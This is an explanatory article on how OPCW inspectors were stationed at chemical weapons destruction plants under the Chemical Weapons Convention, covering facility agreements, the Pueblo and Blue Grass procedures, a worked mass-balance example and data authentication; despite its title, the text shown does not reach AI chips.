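# Continuous inspector presence at chemical weapons destruction facilities, and what it suggests for overseeing AI chips

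## Why were inspectors stationed at chemical weapons destruction plants?

Continuous inspector presence is a method of arms control verification in which an international body keeps its own inspectors at a site for as long as a sensitive activity lasts, instead of sending them on occasional visits. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) used this method at plants that were destroying chemical weapons, where its inspectors worked with cameras, sensors and seals. Their work began in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. It continued until July 2023, when a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the declared stockpiles, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin.

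### The Convention and the OPCW

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. It now has 193 parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members outside it.

Inspectors were stationed at the plants because the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges any party that has chemical weapons to destroy them. Each party also promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do these things. The promise holds even against an enemy that has used such weapons first. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered only use in war, and the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, written before the Convention took effect, treats the Protocol as only a ban on first use for the United States.

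Here, "chemical weapon" covers any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one), unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The term also covers shells and bombs designed to release such chemicals, even when empty, and equipment made specifically for using those munitions.

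Three organs run the OPCW. The Conference of the States Parties includes all member states and makes the final decisions. Between its sessions, the Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, oversees how the treaty is carried out. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, and receives the declarations in which states list their weapons and facilities. *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, points out that the Secretariat depends on states to declare accurately.

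The approval of an inspection plan for a new destruction plant shows the division of labour most clearly. Under Part IV(A) of the treaty's Verification Annex, the Secretariat drafts the plan and settles the details with the state that owns the plant. It then forwards the plan to the Council, and the plan goes ahead if no Council member objects. If there are difficulties, the Council consults the state and refers any they cannot resolve to the Conference. The process is similar when a state requests more time to finish destruction, with the Council making a recommendation and the Conference deciding.

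### Who had chemical weapons, and how much

Eight states declared stockpiles. Together they held 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, according to NACWC's *Destruction*, a page by India's national authority for the Convention. The treaty sorts declared weapons into three categories, mainly to set the timetable for destroying them:

- Category 1 covers weapons based on the chemicals in the treaty's Schedule 1, a list that includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX and blister agents such as sulfur mustard. It accounted for 70,493 tonnes.
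- Category 2 covers weapons based on any other toxic chemical, for instance phosgene. It accounted for the remaining 1,811 tonnes.
- Category 3 covers unfilled munitions and devices, and equipment designed specifically for use with chemical weapons. It contains no agent and so adds nothing to the tonnage; the treaty measures it by fill volume or by number of items.

Russia and the United States held about 96 per cent of the Category 1 agent. GAO put their declared stocks at 40,000 and 27,771 tonnes respectively. Russia stored 32,500 tonnes of nerve agent and 7,500 tonnes of blister agent at seven sites. The other possessors in 2004 were Albania, India, Libya (23 tonnes) and a country that appears in the report only as "A State Party" because it did not want its name published. Iraq and Syria joined the treaty later, bringing the number of possessors to eight.

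This concentration shaped the rules, because Russia and the United States had built their arsenals against each other and each had to give up its weapons while the other still had some. The treaty therefore follows a principle of "levelling out", under which a state with a larger stockpile destroys more each year, so that all possessors finish at the same time. The considerations behind the schedule, given in Part IV(A), include the parties' interest in undiminished security during the destruction period and building confidence early in that period.

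### What counts as destruction

The legal definition of destruction requires a process that converts the chemical, in an "essentially irreversible way", into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons, and that leaves the munition or device irreversibly unusable as such. According to the U.S. government commentary, the drafters included "essentially" because a strictly irreversible chemical reaction is close to impossible. They also did not tie the definition to a particular technique. A shell's metal may be scrapped and reused, provided nobody can use it as a shell again.

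Each state chooses how to destroy its chemical weapons, but it may not dump them in any body of water, bury them on land or burn them in open pits. It must destroy them at a facility designed and equipped for the purpose, and it must build and run that facility so that inspectors can verify the process.

Most plants used incineration or neutralisation. In incineration, machinery typically drains the agent from the munition and feeds it into a furnace, while a separate furnace burns the residue off the emptied metal parts. In neutralisation, the plant mixes the agent with water or a caustic solution, which breaks the toxic molecules apart. This leaves a liquid called hydrolysate, which is far less dangerous than the agent but still needs treatment. The plant at Pueblo, Colorado, had a stockpile of 2,613 U.S. tons of mustard agent in artillery and mortar rounds. It used microbes to digest its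 hydrolysate and a detonation chamber to supplement the main line. The Pueblo plant and the one at Blue Grass, Kentucky, grew out of a programme that Congress set up in 1996 to test alternatives to incineration.

### Visits for storage, residence for destruction

Article IV of the Convention requires "systematic verification" of both storage depots and destruction plants. The U.S. government took "systematic" to mean "regular or continuous", which allows very different arrangements. Part IV(A) sets different rules for depots and plants.

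At a depot, inspections are meant to ensure that nobody removes weapons undetected. Inspectors take an inventory, instruments may monitor the depot between visits, and the Secretariat chooses the dates of later inspections so that the state cannot predict them. At a destruction plant, inspectors have to confirm the identity and quantity of the weapons before destruction and then confirm that the plant has destroyed them, so they have access during the entire active phase of destruction.

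The wording does not quite require inspectors to be at the plant continuously. Each facility agreement, the site-specific document between the state and the OPCW, must provide for "continuous monitoring with on-site instruments and physical presence of inspectors", and "continuous" could apply to the instruments alone. In its commentary, the U.S. government expected the Secretariat to establish what would "probably be a continuous presence". By 2004 this was ordinary practice, and GAO reported that inspectors continuously monitored destruction at operating plants.

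Inspectors were stationed at destruction plants but only visited storage depots. The usual explanation for this difference is based on what an inspector who arrives late can still find out. Suppose inspectors visit a depot once a year, and between visits the state secretly removes fifty shells. The next count will be fifty shells short. Parties may take declared weapons out of storage essentially only to destroy them, so a shortfall with no matching delivery to a destruction plant is already evidence of a violation.

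If inspectors visited a destruction plant only once a year, they would struggle to tell whether the state had diverted fifty shells from the line. Both the diverted and the destroyed shells would be gone, leaving the inspectors with scrap metal, ash or hydrolysate, and records written by the state they were inspecting. Inspectors can count stored shells a year later, but once the plant has drained and burned a shell, the best evidence of what it contained and where it went is what somebody observed or measured at the time.

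After destruction, inspectors can still count shell casings and analyse residues, which show that the plant destroyed something. This evidence is a much weaker guide to how much agent a particular batch contained, or to whether the plant received the whole batch. Consistent with this, Part IV(A) says inspectors may tag a munition at a depot so that they can have its contents sampled later. The state may postpone the sampling, but only until the end of destruction operations, after which nothing is left to sample.

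Continuous presence makes most sense where the process consumes the evidence and the items are also small enough to steal. The treaty requires states to destroy the factories that made chemical weapons too, and demolition is about as irreversible as burning. But a state cannot secretly remove a factory while demolishing it, and an inspector who comes afterwards can see that the building is gone.

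### Did the negotiators give this reason?

The negotiating papers show fairly well when continuous presence entered the talks and who accepted it. They are much less helpful on why.

A decade before the treaty was ready, the United States (1983) proposed in Geneva that the destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles be verified "on a continuous basis until destruction is completed", using both inspectors and sensors. The same February paper, which set out detailed US views on a chemical weapons ban, proposed inspecting declared stockpiles "on an agreed basis" and production plants only at agreed intervals. The passages that set these levels give no reasons for them.

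In July of that year the United States presented model procedures for on-site inspection. It argued that discussing concepts and general principles would not by itself produce a common approach to verifying destruction, and that delegations needed to see how a proposal would work. Its paper therefore used an operating American plant, the Chemical Agent Munitions Disposal System, as an example. The paper covered two methods of incineration and possible ways to monitor each, as well as the inspectors and the security of equipment and data.

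In February 1984, the Soviet Union said it could agree to a "permanent presence" of international inspectors at destruction facilities, according to a report on that year's talks available through the legal database vLex. The report describes this as a departure from earlier Soviet policy. In April, the Soviet Union followed with a one-page paper, *Proposal concerning the content of procedures* (1984), on how to verify that stockpiles had been destroyed. The two countries that would later declare almost all of the world's Category 1 agent had therefore both accepted the principle of a permanent inspector presence about eight years before negotiators finished the treaty.

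The United States and the Soviet Union then worked out much of the detail between themselves, and in June 1990 they signed a bilateral agreement to cut their stockpiles. The agreement commits both sides to cooperate in developing, testing and carrying out inspection procedures; the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put the text online. According to the U.S. government commentary, the verification provisions of Part IV(A) come from the draft protocol for implementing that agreement. If anyone wrote down a full rationale for resident inspectors, it may well be in the bilateral papers.

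Article IV of the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention* (June 1992) applies the same phrase, "systematic international on-site verification", to storage and destruction sites. It gives no reason to treat them differently, so it does not explain why inspectors were stationed at destruction plants.

The U.S. government comes closer to an explanation in its commentary on the paragraph that gives inspectors their rights inside a plant. It says inspectors need enough access to the physical process to rule out diversion and verify total destruction. They should also be able to check that the whole process is a closed system from which nobody can divert anything. The government thus explains what inspectors had to establish, but it does not say that the evidence would be lost if they were absent, which would explain why they had to be there.

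The same commentary suggests that full verification might be "neither necessary nor practical" at plants due to close soon after the treaty took effect, such as the American one on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that inspectors must be present because destruction removes the evidence. A shell burned in a plant's last months leaves no more evidence than any other, so a strict version of that argument would require resident inspectors at a closing plant as much as at a new one. The drafters did require the transitional arrangements to verify destruction throughout the period they covered, but they were evidently prepared to weigh assurance against cost and disruption.

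The concern for undiminished security during the destruction period suggests another motive. Two rivals disarming in step over ten years want to track each other's progress, because an audit at the end would come too late for either to react. This supports frequent checks more clearly than permanent residence, and the link to resident inspectors is again an inference.

The explanation that the evidence exists only while the process runs is best read as a reconstruction. It fits the rules the negotiators wrote, and it accounts for the contrast with storage better than anything in the February 1983 paper, Article IV of the 1992 draft or the American commentary on the destruction paragraphs. It does not appear as the reason in any of those texts, perhaps because the delegates thought it too obvious to state.

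## What could inspectors demand, and how was a plant prepared for them?

A state had to start preparing a destruction plant for inspectors at least nine months before the plant destroyed its first weapon. Most of the rules are in Part IV(A) of the Convention's Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV* reproduces with paragraph numbers. The main deadlines fall a set time before destruction begins.

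### The months before start-up

The state first sends the Technical Secretariat "detailed facility information" about the plant. This includes drawings of the building, process, piping and instruments, and descriptions of the equipment that drains, holds and destroys the agent. The state must also give flow rates, temperatures and pressures, the plant's capacity for each type of weapon, and how completely the process should destroy the agent. Inspectors can later use these figures to judge whether the plant is running as designed.

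The package must also describe the waste products and their final disposal, the inspectors' living quarters and workspace, and the state's suggestions for verification. The state adds operating manuals, safety and medical plans, laboratory quality-control manuals and environmental permits. Part IV(A) leaves the deadline for all of this to the Conference.

The Secretariat may then consult the state about the plant's design, but it cannot veto the design. Under paragraph 35, the purposes of these talks include making sure that the plant will destroy the weapons and that inspectors will be able to verify the destruction. Early talks are useful to both sides because moving a sampling point is far cheaper on a drawing than in a finished building.

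At least 270 days before destruction starts, the Secretariat gives the state a draft inspection plan to comment on. At least 240 days before, it sends a team on an initial visit to get to know the plant and assess whether the plan is adequate. Since the visit may come a month after the draft, the Secretariat may have to write the draft using only documents and what it has learned at other plants.

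The Executive Council should finish reviewing the agreed plan at least 180 days before the start. It should check that the plan serves the aims of verification and is "efficient and practical". The facility agreement is due by the same date under Part III of the Annex (the Federation of American Scientists' *General Provisions for Verification Measures Pursuant to Articles IV, V and VI*).

Inspectors gain access to the plant at least 60 days before destruction starts. They supervise the installation of the inspection equipment, test it and carry out a final engineering review. According to the OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000), the review may include checking that the process matches the design the state submitted and that the monitoring equipment works. Inspectors may also arrange for more equipment during the review. If they find a problem,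 the facility agreement may be amended, but only if the Secretariat and the state both agree.

Once the plant is running, the state must notify the inspection team leader in writing at least four hours before each shipment leaves a storage depot. The notice must cover what the shipment contains, how it will travel, when it should arrive, and any munitions in it that inspectors have tagged.

### The facility agreement

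The facility agreement turns the treaty's general rights into procedures for a particular building. Paragraph 59 requires both instruments and the physical presence of inspectors, so a state could not replace the inspectors entirely with cameras.

The OPCW's model agreement includes a section on "Staffing Arrangements for Continuous Presence of Inspectors". The model was written for plants that destroyed weapons continuously, and other plants could negotiate changes. Part III requires facility agreements to follow such models, but the Conference did not adopt this one until May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect.

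The agreement for the Explosive Destruction System at Pueblo, Colorado, which the Council approved in July 2014, shows what filling in the model involved. Workers there placed a munition in a containment vessel, blew it open with shaped charges and treated the agent with chemicals. The revised text, in the OPCW's *Modifications to the Facility Agreement* (2018), has 32 attachments that cover matters as small as radio frequencies and where inspectors may smoke.

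The model left blanks for how often inspectors could rotate. At Pueblo, the OPCW could replace inspectors at most once every 21 days, had to change at least a third of the team each time, and had to give seven days' notice.

Once the inspection began, the agreement treated it as continuous except during long shutdowns. Inspectors could stay through a planned break in destruction unless the United States expected it to last more than 120 days. During a longer break, they could still visit, for example to service equipment or investigate an odd reading.

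If the team had left or scaled back its work, the United States had to give at least ten days' notice before destroying weapons again. But the agreement provided that the restart would not depend on the OPCW getting its inspectors back in position, so on paper the plant could have resumed work before the full team returned.

### What inspectors could check

Paragraph 66 gives inspectors the right to verify seven things, using both their own presence and instruments:

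- the arrival of chemical weapons at the plant;
- the temporary holding area, and the type and quantity of weapons in it;
- the type and quantity of weapons being destroyed;
- the process of destruction;
- the end-product;
- the mutilation of metal parts;
- the integrity of the process and of the facility as a whole.

Most items on the list cover a weapon's path from the gate to the waste container. The last covers the building itself, because inspectors who count what enters and analyse what comes out could still miss material that leaves by another exit. At Pueblo, they could therefore ask for seals on piping, wiring and unused gates.

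Inspectors also have a right to "unimpeded access" to all parts of the plant and its stores, including the inside of any munition or container. They follow the facility agreement in using this right, so the state has a say in how access works.

The state also has some say in what the inspectors examine. At a storage depot, the inspectors choose the items. At a destruction plant, they choose them in line with the verification plan, which the state has agreed to and the Council has approved. The state can influence the method of selection beforehand, but it does not pick the items itself.

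Part II of the Annex, *General Rules of Verification*, adds limits that apply to all inspections. Inspectors must follow the site's safety rules and may not operate the plant. If they want to see a particular operation, they ask the plant's representative, who carries it out "to the extent possible". The state may send escorts with them, provided the escorts do not delay or hinder the work.

The state's people also gather some of the evidence. They take photographs at the inspectors' request, and normally the samples too, while inspectors watch. Inspectors may interview any employee, but only with a state representative in the room. The representative may object that a question is irrelevant. If the team leader insists that it is relevant, the team submits it in writing and may record any refusal to answer in its report.

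Safety was the strongest limit on access at Pueblo. Inspectors without the necessary protective equipment and training had to watch the destruction process from observation areas or by camera, and US safety staff could keep them out of an area they considered dangerous. The OPCW's agreement required the United States to explain a refusal and offer another way to do the check. The inspectors then recorded the refusal, the explanation and their own comments.

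"Unimpeded" is therefore best understood to mean that no part of a plant is permanently off limits, not that an inspector could open any door at any time. Whether an alternative was good enough would depend on the check it replaced. For example, a camera is a better substitute for watching a shell enter the vessel than for taking a sample from it.

### Whose instruments?

Each side had some reason to distrust the other's equipment. A foreign computer or camera inside a military site might record more than the inspection required, while a gauge belonging to the inspected state might give false readings.

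Under paragraph 11 of Part III, the state may examine any instrument that inspectors use or install, and may have it tested in front of its own representatives. The same paragraph lets inspectors use the instruments that the state installed to monitor the destruction process, and they may first inspect those instruments and have them tested in their presence. When inspectors rely on information from the plant's routine operations, Part IV(A) requires "appropriate data authentication", meaning checks that the readings are genuine and unaltered.

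*General Rules of Verification* lets the state check the equipment that inspectors bring with them. The Secretariat draws up a list of equipment for the Conference to approve. It keeps the approved equipment in its custody, calibrates it and protects it against tampering. When a team arrives, the state may compare each item with its description and turn away anything that does not match or lacks the right authentication. The state may not otherwise stop inspectors from bringing approved equipment that the Secretariat considers necessary.

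Part III also requires the state to report at once any event that may affect the installed monitoring system. If the system shows an anomaly, the Secretariat must immediately establish whether the equipment failed or something happened at the plant. If it still cannot tell, it must find out, sending people to the site if necessary.

The Secretariat's right to have monitoring instruments installed was weaker in practice than it looks in the treaty. Part III grants this right in conformity with the facility agreement, but the OPCW's model agreement makes it "subject to the agreement of the inspected State Party". A state that preferred its own cameras could therefore refuse the OPCW's, although it still had to provide for on-site instruments of some kind.

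At Pueblo, the United States installed five cameras for the inspectors' exclusive use and gave them screens showing the views from eleven more, which plant staff controlled. Inspectors could ask for seals on the device that recorded footage from their five cameras. The attachment to Pueblo's agreement for monitoring instruments that the OPCW owned and installed reads "Not applicable at this time". When inspectors used their own digital camera, US personnel kept the memory card.

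Paragraph 59 allows this arrangement because it does not specify who must own the instruments. The arrangement makes the inspectors' assurance depend more on authentication, because the inspected state supplied both the weapons and the cameras monitoring them.

### Immunity, and the right to refuse an inspector

Inspectors live and work in the country they are inspecting, so they need protection from its authorities. *General Rules of Verification* gives them much the same immunities as diplomats. The authorities may not arrest them, enter their living quarters or offices without consent, or seize their papers. Their samples and approved equipment have similar protection, though the equipment is still subject to checks. Inspectors may also communicate with the Secretariat in code.

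Inspectors' immunity for their official work continues after they leave the country. They must still respect local law. The Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, may waive an inspector's immunity from jurisdiction if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the treaty's implementation.

States can protect themselves by rejecting individual inspectors. The Secretariat sends every member state the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of the inspectors it proposes. A state then has 30 days from acknowledging the list to reject anyone on it, without giving a reason. A rejected inspector may not work on that state's territory but can still work elsewhere. A state may also object later to an inspector it has already accepted, and the objection takes effect after 30 days.

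Once the Secretariat has announced an inspection, a state may not seek to remove anyone named on the team, so it cannot use this right to break up a team on its way to a site. If a state's refusals leave the Secretariat with too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the work, the Director-General must take the matter to the Council.

### Storage depots

Inspectors at storage depots had similar rights of access, but they made unpredictable visits. The Secretariat gave 48 hours' notice of each visit and could give less to deal with an urgent problem.

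On arrival, the team receives a list of the storage buildings and the number of weapons of each type in each one. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Storage Facilities* (1999) limits the opening briefing to three hours, and the inspection period begins once the preliminaries are over. Inspectors may then count everything at the depot, everything in buildings they select, or every weapon of one or more types, and compare the count with the records. Even a partial count could reveal a discrepancy anywhere in the depot, because the state does not know beforehand which buildings or types the inspectors will choose.

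During the inventory that follows a state's declaration, inspectors seal parts of the depot so that nobody can move stock while they count. They remove these seals afterwards unless they have agreed otherwise with the state. A munition chosen for later sampling carries a tag. The tag shows whether anyone has tried to remove or alter it, and inspectors at the destruction plant use it to recognise the munition when it arrives.

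The state may maintain its stored weapons, but it may not replace the agent or the munition bodies, or modify the weapons' original characteristics. The Secretariat may monitor this maintenance. Without such a rule, the state could swap the contents of its shells and the depot would still pass every count.

Visits continue until the last weapon has left the depot. The Secretariat then confirms that the depot is empty and removes its instruments. Inspectors at the plant verify each shipment's arrival and check its contents before destruction. Any weapons store on the plant's grounds remains under systematic verification until it is empty.

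### Plants already running in 1997

A plant that was already burning weapons when the treaty took effect could not meet a deadline of 270 days before start-up. Part IV(A) therefore created transitional arrangements for destruction during the treaty's first 390 days, until late May 1998.

For each such plant, the OPCW and the state agreed on a package consisting of a temporary facility agreement, inspections, instruments and a period of validity. The Secretariat based its recommendation on the detailed facility information and a visit to the plant. The Council had to approve the package within 60 days after the treaty took effect for that state. The arrangements had to verify destruction without hampering work in progress.

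Other rules for existing plants were meant to limit disruption. An initial visit could last no more than five days and involve no more than 15 people, and the state did not have to decontaminate the plant first. Installing and testing the inspection equipment could halt destruction, but only for as long as necessary and never for more than 60 days.

A full facility agreement was normally due within 210 days after the treaty took effect for the state. The Council could instead decide that the transitional arrangements were enough, an option Part III mentions specifically for plants that would close within two years. Such a plant could finish its work without a full agreement, though its owner still had to accept inspections and on-site instruments.

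The transitional period also gave the new Secretariat time to organise itself. The earliest plant on the normal timetable would begin destruction on day 390 after the treaty took effect, so its draft inspection plan was due by day 120. The Secretariat therefore had about four months to recruit people who could read a chemical plant's piping diagrams and write a plan for inspecting it.

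## How did a team on site establish that weapons had been destroyed?

Inspectors followed each batch of weapons from the storage depot to the waste container and compared what went in with what came out. In 2004, GAO described the work as watching weapons arrive and checking the type and quantity the plant destroyed. A count showed how many munitions had entered the process, and chemical tests showed whether the agent had been destroyed. Cameras and seals covered the times when no inspector was watching.

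The Explosive Destruction System at Pueblo is a good plant for following a batch because the OPCW's agreement for it sets out the checks step by step. The unit blew open mustard munitions inside a sealed vessel, so nobody drained or weighed the agent beforehand. The agreement lists what inspectors were entitled to do, not necessarily what they did on a given day.

### From the depot to the holding area

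The depot's storage officer first had to give the inspection team leader at least four hours' notice of the shipment, or 24 hours' notice for weekend deliveries where feasible. The notice form listed the munition's military designation and the planned and actual quantities.

An enclosed truck then took the munitions to the temporary holding area, a storage structure at the unit. Inspectors could watch the delivery on camera, compare it with the Army's accountability form and go inside to count the munitions. They could therefore detect if a munition had left the depot but never arrived.

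Some munitions travelled in overpacks, which are sealed outer containers. The agreement did not let anyone open these for a count outside normal operations, so inspectors partly relied on an overpack's label until workers unpacked it for destruction.

Inspectors at the depot could check the same shipments against the weapons still in storage. An inspection team accounted for every weapon stored at Blue Grass, Kentucky, during a three-day visit in April. The team also reviewed the paperwork for all munitions sent to the destruction plant since the previous inspection in October 2020, according to the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success*. If a depot held 1,000 rockets in October and shipped 300, inspectors should find 700 there in April and 300 arrivals in the plant's records. To hide a missing rocket, a state would have to falsify both sets of records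 and get past both counts.

At Pueblo, inspectors could have the holding area sealed outside working hours, and staff removed the seal the next morning while the inspectors watched. If the seal was broken, somebody might have gone in, and the team would have to count the contents again to find out whether anything was missing.

Munitions occasionally had to go back to the depot, for instance during a long shutdown. The United States had to announce the return on the same form, and inspectors could count the items before they left. Without this rule, a return trip would have been an easy way to remove munitions that the plant had already recorded as received.

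Inspectors could also choose munitions for sampling. Plant staff attached the tags while inspectors watched. If a munition already had a tag from the depot, the tag's number appeared on the outside of the overpack.

### Into the vessel

Each day, the United States told inspectors how many munitions of each type the unit would destroy. Inspectors could watch, by camera or in person, as workers moved the munitions from the holding area, unpacked them and loaded them into the vessel.

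The inspectors' five cameras covered places where a munition might leave the process. Two showed the vessel doors and the rear doors of the enclosures around them. The others covered the entry gate, the holding area and an approach to the site. The plant's eleven cameras added closer views, including the supply tanks and the tables where workers unpacked munitions.

The recorder kept about seven days of footage, so inspectors could check a loading they had not watched live. If a camera failed, the United States had to tell the inspectors promptly and, where applicable, help them observe in person or use another method until it was repaired.

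After the vessel closed, explosive charges cut the munitions open. Operators then pumped in water and monoethanolamine, a chemical that breaks down mustard. Nobody could see this happen, so inspectors relied on gauges for the vessel's pressure and temperature. The readings should differ from those of a normal run if nothing detonated or if operators skipped the heating. Inspectors couldn't reliably tell from the gauges how many munitions were inside, but they had footage of the loading for that.

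A state could in principle also cheat by destroying a dummy munition and keeping the live one, because the unit sometimes received test items that resembled real weapons. The United States and the OPCW had therefore drawn up a list of features that distinguished dummies from real munitions. Inspectors could count the dummies on site, but they had to leave the results out of their official reports and could not take the records away.

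### What the liquid could show

After treatment, operators sampled the liquid in the vessel or the container that collected the waste. A laboratory on site tested the sample, typically with a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its components, linked to a mass spectrometer, which identifies them. The mustard counted as destroyed when it made up less than 0.1 per cent of the liquid by weight.

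This limit is a concentration, so it does not by itself show what share of the agent the process destroyed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a load containing 20 kg of mustard becomes 400 kg of liquid. If none of the mustard reacted, it would make up 5 per cent of the liquid. A reading of 0.1 per cent means that 0.4 kg remains and the process has destroyed 98 per cent. But operators could also reach 0.1 per cent by diluting the 20 kg to 20 tonnes, without destroying any of it. Inspectors therefore needed to know roughly how much liquid the process produced, and evidence that a reaction had taken place also helped.

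The laboratory got that evidence by looking for 1,4-thioxane and 1,4-dithiane, two compounds that mustard leaves behind when it breaks down. These compounds also helped identify the original agent, because the Pueblo unit had no equipment for removing pure agent from a munition. When inspectors tagged a munition, the laboratory tested the combined waste from the load that contained it. Under the agreement, samples of the agent itself were to come from similar munitions at the main Pueblo plant.

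If the state had filled every shell in a load with water, the two compounds would be missing. A single water-filled shell among several real ones would be harder to detect, because the real ones would supply both compounds. The agreement used the compounds' presence as the indicator and set no expected amount.

### The metal, the records and the total

Before opening the vessel, operators could test the vapour inside for mustard. They then decontaminated the metal fragments, and an air monitor could test the bagged pieces for remaining vapour. Inspectors could look at the casings directly, in photographs or on camera to confirm that they were unusable.

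Inspectors could also search any departing vehicle, in case someone had hidden a live munition under the scrap metal, and they told the escorts when it could leave.

After the laboratory finished, staff filed a destruction memorandum and made a copy available to the inspectors, who could compare it with the shipping form, their own count, the footage and the laboratory result. Inspectors could also ask for the daily operations reports and other routine records, which the United States had to provide within 24 hours. An inspector signed each measurement the team took or requested. If the two sides could not resolve a discrepancy, each recorded its method and result.

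The team summarised its findings in a monthly report, which also included any open questions. The US representative countersigned the report to show that he or she had seen it, and could attach written comments.

The monthly figures became part of a national total. Part IV(A) required each possessor state to report, within 60 days of the end of the year, the actual amounts destroyed at each plant. At the end of an active phase, inspectors took an inventory of the weapons that had left storage for destruction and checked the inventory of those that remained. The OPCW Secretariat then confirmed the state's declaration that it had destroyed the designated quantity.

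The tonnage in such a declaration could be less certain than the number of munitions. States declare a nominal weight of fill for each type of munition, and the Pueblo unit could not weigh what was actually inside, so its total in tonnes had to come largely from multiplying the number of shells by their declared fill.

### Rockets at Blue Grass

The plant at Blue Grass instead drained and neutralised the nerve agent, either VX or sarin, in its M55 rockets. It worked in campaigns, each covering one type of munition. Bechtel's *Kentucky Plant Begins Destroying GB Nerve Agent Rockets* (2022), a press release from the lead contractor, says that the plant processed more than 17,000 VX rockets before it started on the sarin rockets. The sarin rockets had made up over half of Kentucky's original stockpile.

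Draining split each rocket into several parts that needed separate treatment. According to PEO ACWA (2026), the US Army office responsible for the programme, the hydrolysate went to a hazardous waste facility elsewhere, and a detonation chamber destroyed the drained warheads. *US Chemical Weapons Stockpile Nears End*, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, reported that workers put the drained warheads in containers and stored them at the depot until the chamber could take them. The rocket motors were to go to Anniston, Alabama.

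A record that a rocket was "destroyed" could be correct about the agent while a large piece of the rocket's metal still had to be treated. The Department of Defense dates the destruction of the last rocket to 7 July 2023. Inspectors visited the depot on 9 August and verified that no chemical munitions remained in storage, but staff were still delivering drained warheads to the plant, as the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention inspection a success* reported. An inspector who tracked only the agent would have given an earlier completion date than one who tracked only the metal. Governments also argued over whether neutralised agent should count as destroyed before the hydrolysate was treated.

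### A worked mass balance

A plant that drains its weapons can weigh the agent, which gives inspectors a second way to check a batch. In this check, called a mass balance, the amount of agent that went in should equal the amount that came out plus whatever stayed behind.

The figures in this example are invented. A plant receives 100 containers, each with a declared fill of 700 kg. Load cells, which are sensors that turn weight into an electrical signal, weigh each container before and after draining. Operators then rinse each container and analyse the rinse water to estimate how much agent had stuck to the inside.

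| Invented batch | Amount |
|---|---|
| Containers counted | 100 |
| Declared total (100 × 700 kg) | 70,000 kg |
| Agent drained, by weight | 69,050 kg |
| Residue left in the containers | 850 kg |
| Unaccounted for | 100 kg |

The batch is 100 kg short. To decide whether that is suspicious, inspectors need to know how large the errors in the other figures are likely to be. Suppose there are four sources of error, each given as a standard deviation, which is a measure of the error's typical size:

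- The true fill differs from the declared fill by 5 kg per container.
- The measurement of drained weight is off by 2 kg per container.
- The estimate of residue is off by 3 kg per container.
- The load cells have a calibration error of 0.1 per cent, or about 70 kg for the batch.

The first three errors vary from container to container, so they partly cancel out. Over 100 containers they grow by a factor of 10 (the square root of 100) instead of 100, to 50 kg, 20 kg and 30 kg. The calibration error affects every reading in the same direction, so it does not cancel. Assuming the four sources are independent of each other, the combined error is:

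√(50² + 20² + 30² + 70²) ≈ 93 kg

A shortfall of 100 kg is therefore unremarkable. If inspectors investigated only shortfalls of more than three standard deviations, or about 280 kg, an honest plant would cause a false alarm about once in 740 batches, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. A loss would typically have to be at least about 280 kg, or 0.4 per cent of the batch, to stand out.

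Even a loss of that size would go undetected half the time, because the errors are as likely to make it look smaller as larger. The loss would have to be about 430 kg to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected.

Counting and weighing catch different kinds of theft. If somebody steals a whole container, the count drops from 100 to 99, and inspectors do not need the load cells to notice. If somebody takes 5 kg from every container, the count is still 100, but the total is 500 kg short and the weights will probably reveal it. If somebody takes only 2 kg from each, inspectors would usually miss it, because the total loss of 200 kg is usually below the threshold and 2 kg is within the error for one container, which is about 6 kg.

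Counting becomes more valuable as the batch grows. With 1,000 containers, the calibration error rises to about 700 kg and the alarm threshold to nearly 2,200 kg. Someone could remove three full containers, or 2,100 kg, without triggering the alarm, but a careful count would still show that three were missing.

Neither method would catch a state that replaced the agent with the same weight of another liquid. Inspectors need chemical analysis to detect that. If five of the 100 containers hold a substitute and inspectors test ten at random, they have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. They would have to test 45 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Testing the liquid left after treatment, as the Pueblo laboratory did, covers more of the batch for less work, but the test could miss a few containers of substitute if the plant mixes their contents with real agent.

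### How inspectors checked the plant's own readings

In this example, the calibration error is larger than the other three errors combined. Someone who controls the calibration of a plant's scales can therefore hide a good deal of agent even if the log accurately records every reading, which is the practical reason for data authentication.

At Pueblo, authentication began with the hardware. The agreement let inspectors walk through the plant before operations and check the layout of the instruments, pipes and wiring, because even an accurate flow meter doesn't measure liquid that runs through another pipe. Seals on the pipes and wiring could help show whether anyone later changed the layout.

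Inspectors could review calibration records for the monitoring equipment both sides had agreed to use. The agreement gives laboratory instruments, flow meters and level indicators as examples. During planned breaks in destruction, inspectors could ask plant staff to calibrate this equipment in front of them.

The laboratory itself had to be checked because it belonged to the United States, which had to demonstrate that the equipment and methods were adequate. When necessary, the OPCW could have the laboratory use the OPCW's own test mixtures and reference database. Because the OPCW knew what was in the mixtures, a wrong result would expose a faulty or manipulated instrument.

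Inspectors could also follow a sample from the vessel to the result, in person or by camera. At their request, US staff divided the sample into eight portions: two for analysis on site, one for the United States and five for laboratories elsewhere, in case the inspectors wanted the result checked. The portions could stay under seal in a locked refrigerator for up to 60 days. If a result did not match the agreed end-product, the inspectors could ask for a repeat.

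For routine samples of liquid waste, the inspectors reviewed the results and witnessed the sampling and analysis only once a month. A laboratory could therefore have followed the procedures on the day inspectors were watching and reported false results on other days. The inspectors could also request extra samples, which reduced that risk if they did so at times the plant could not predict.

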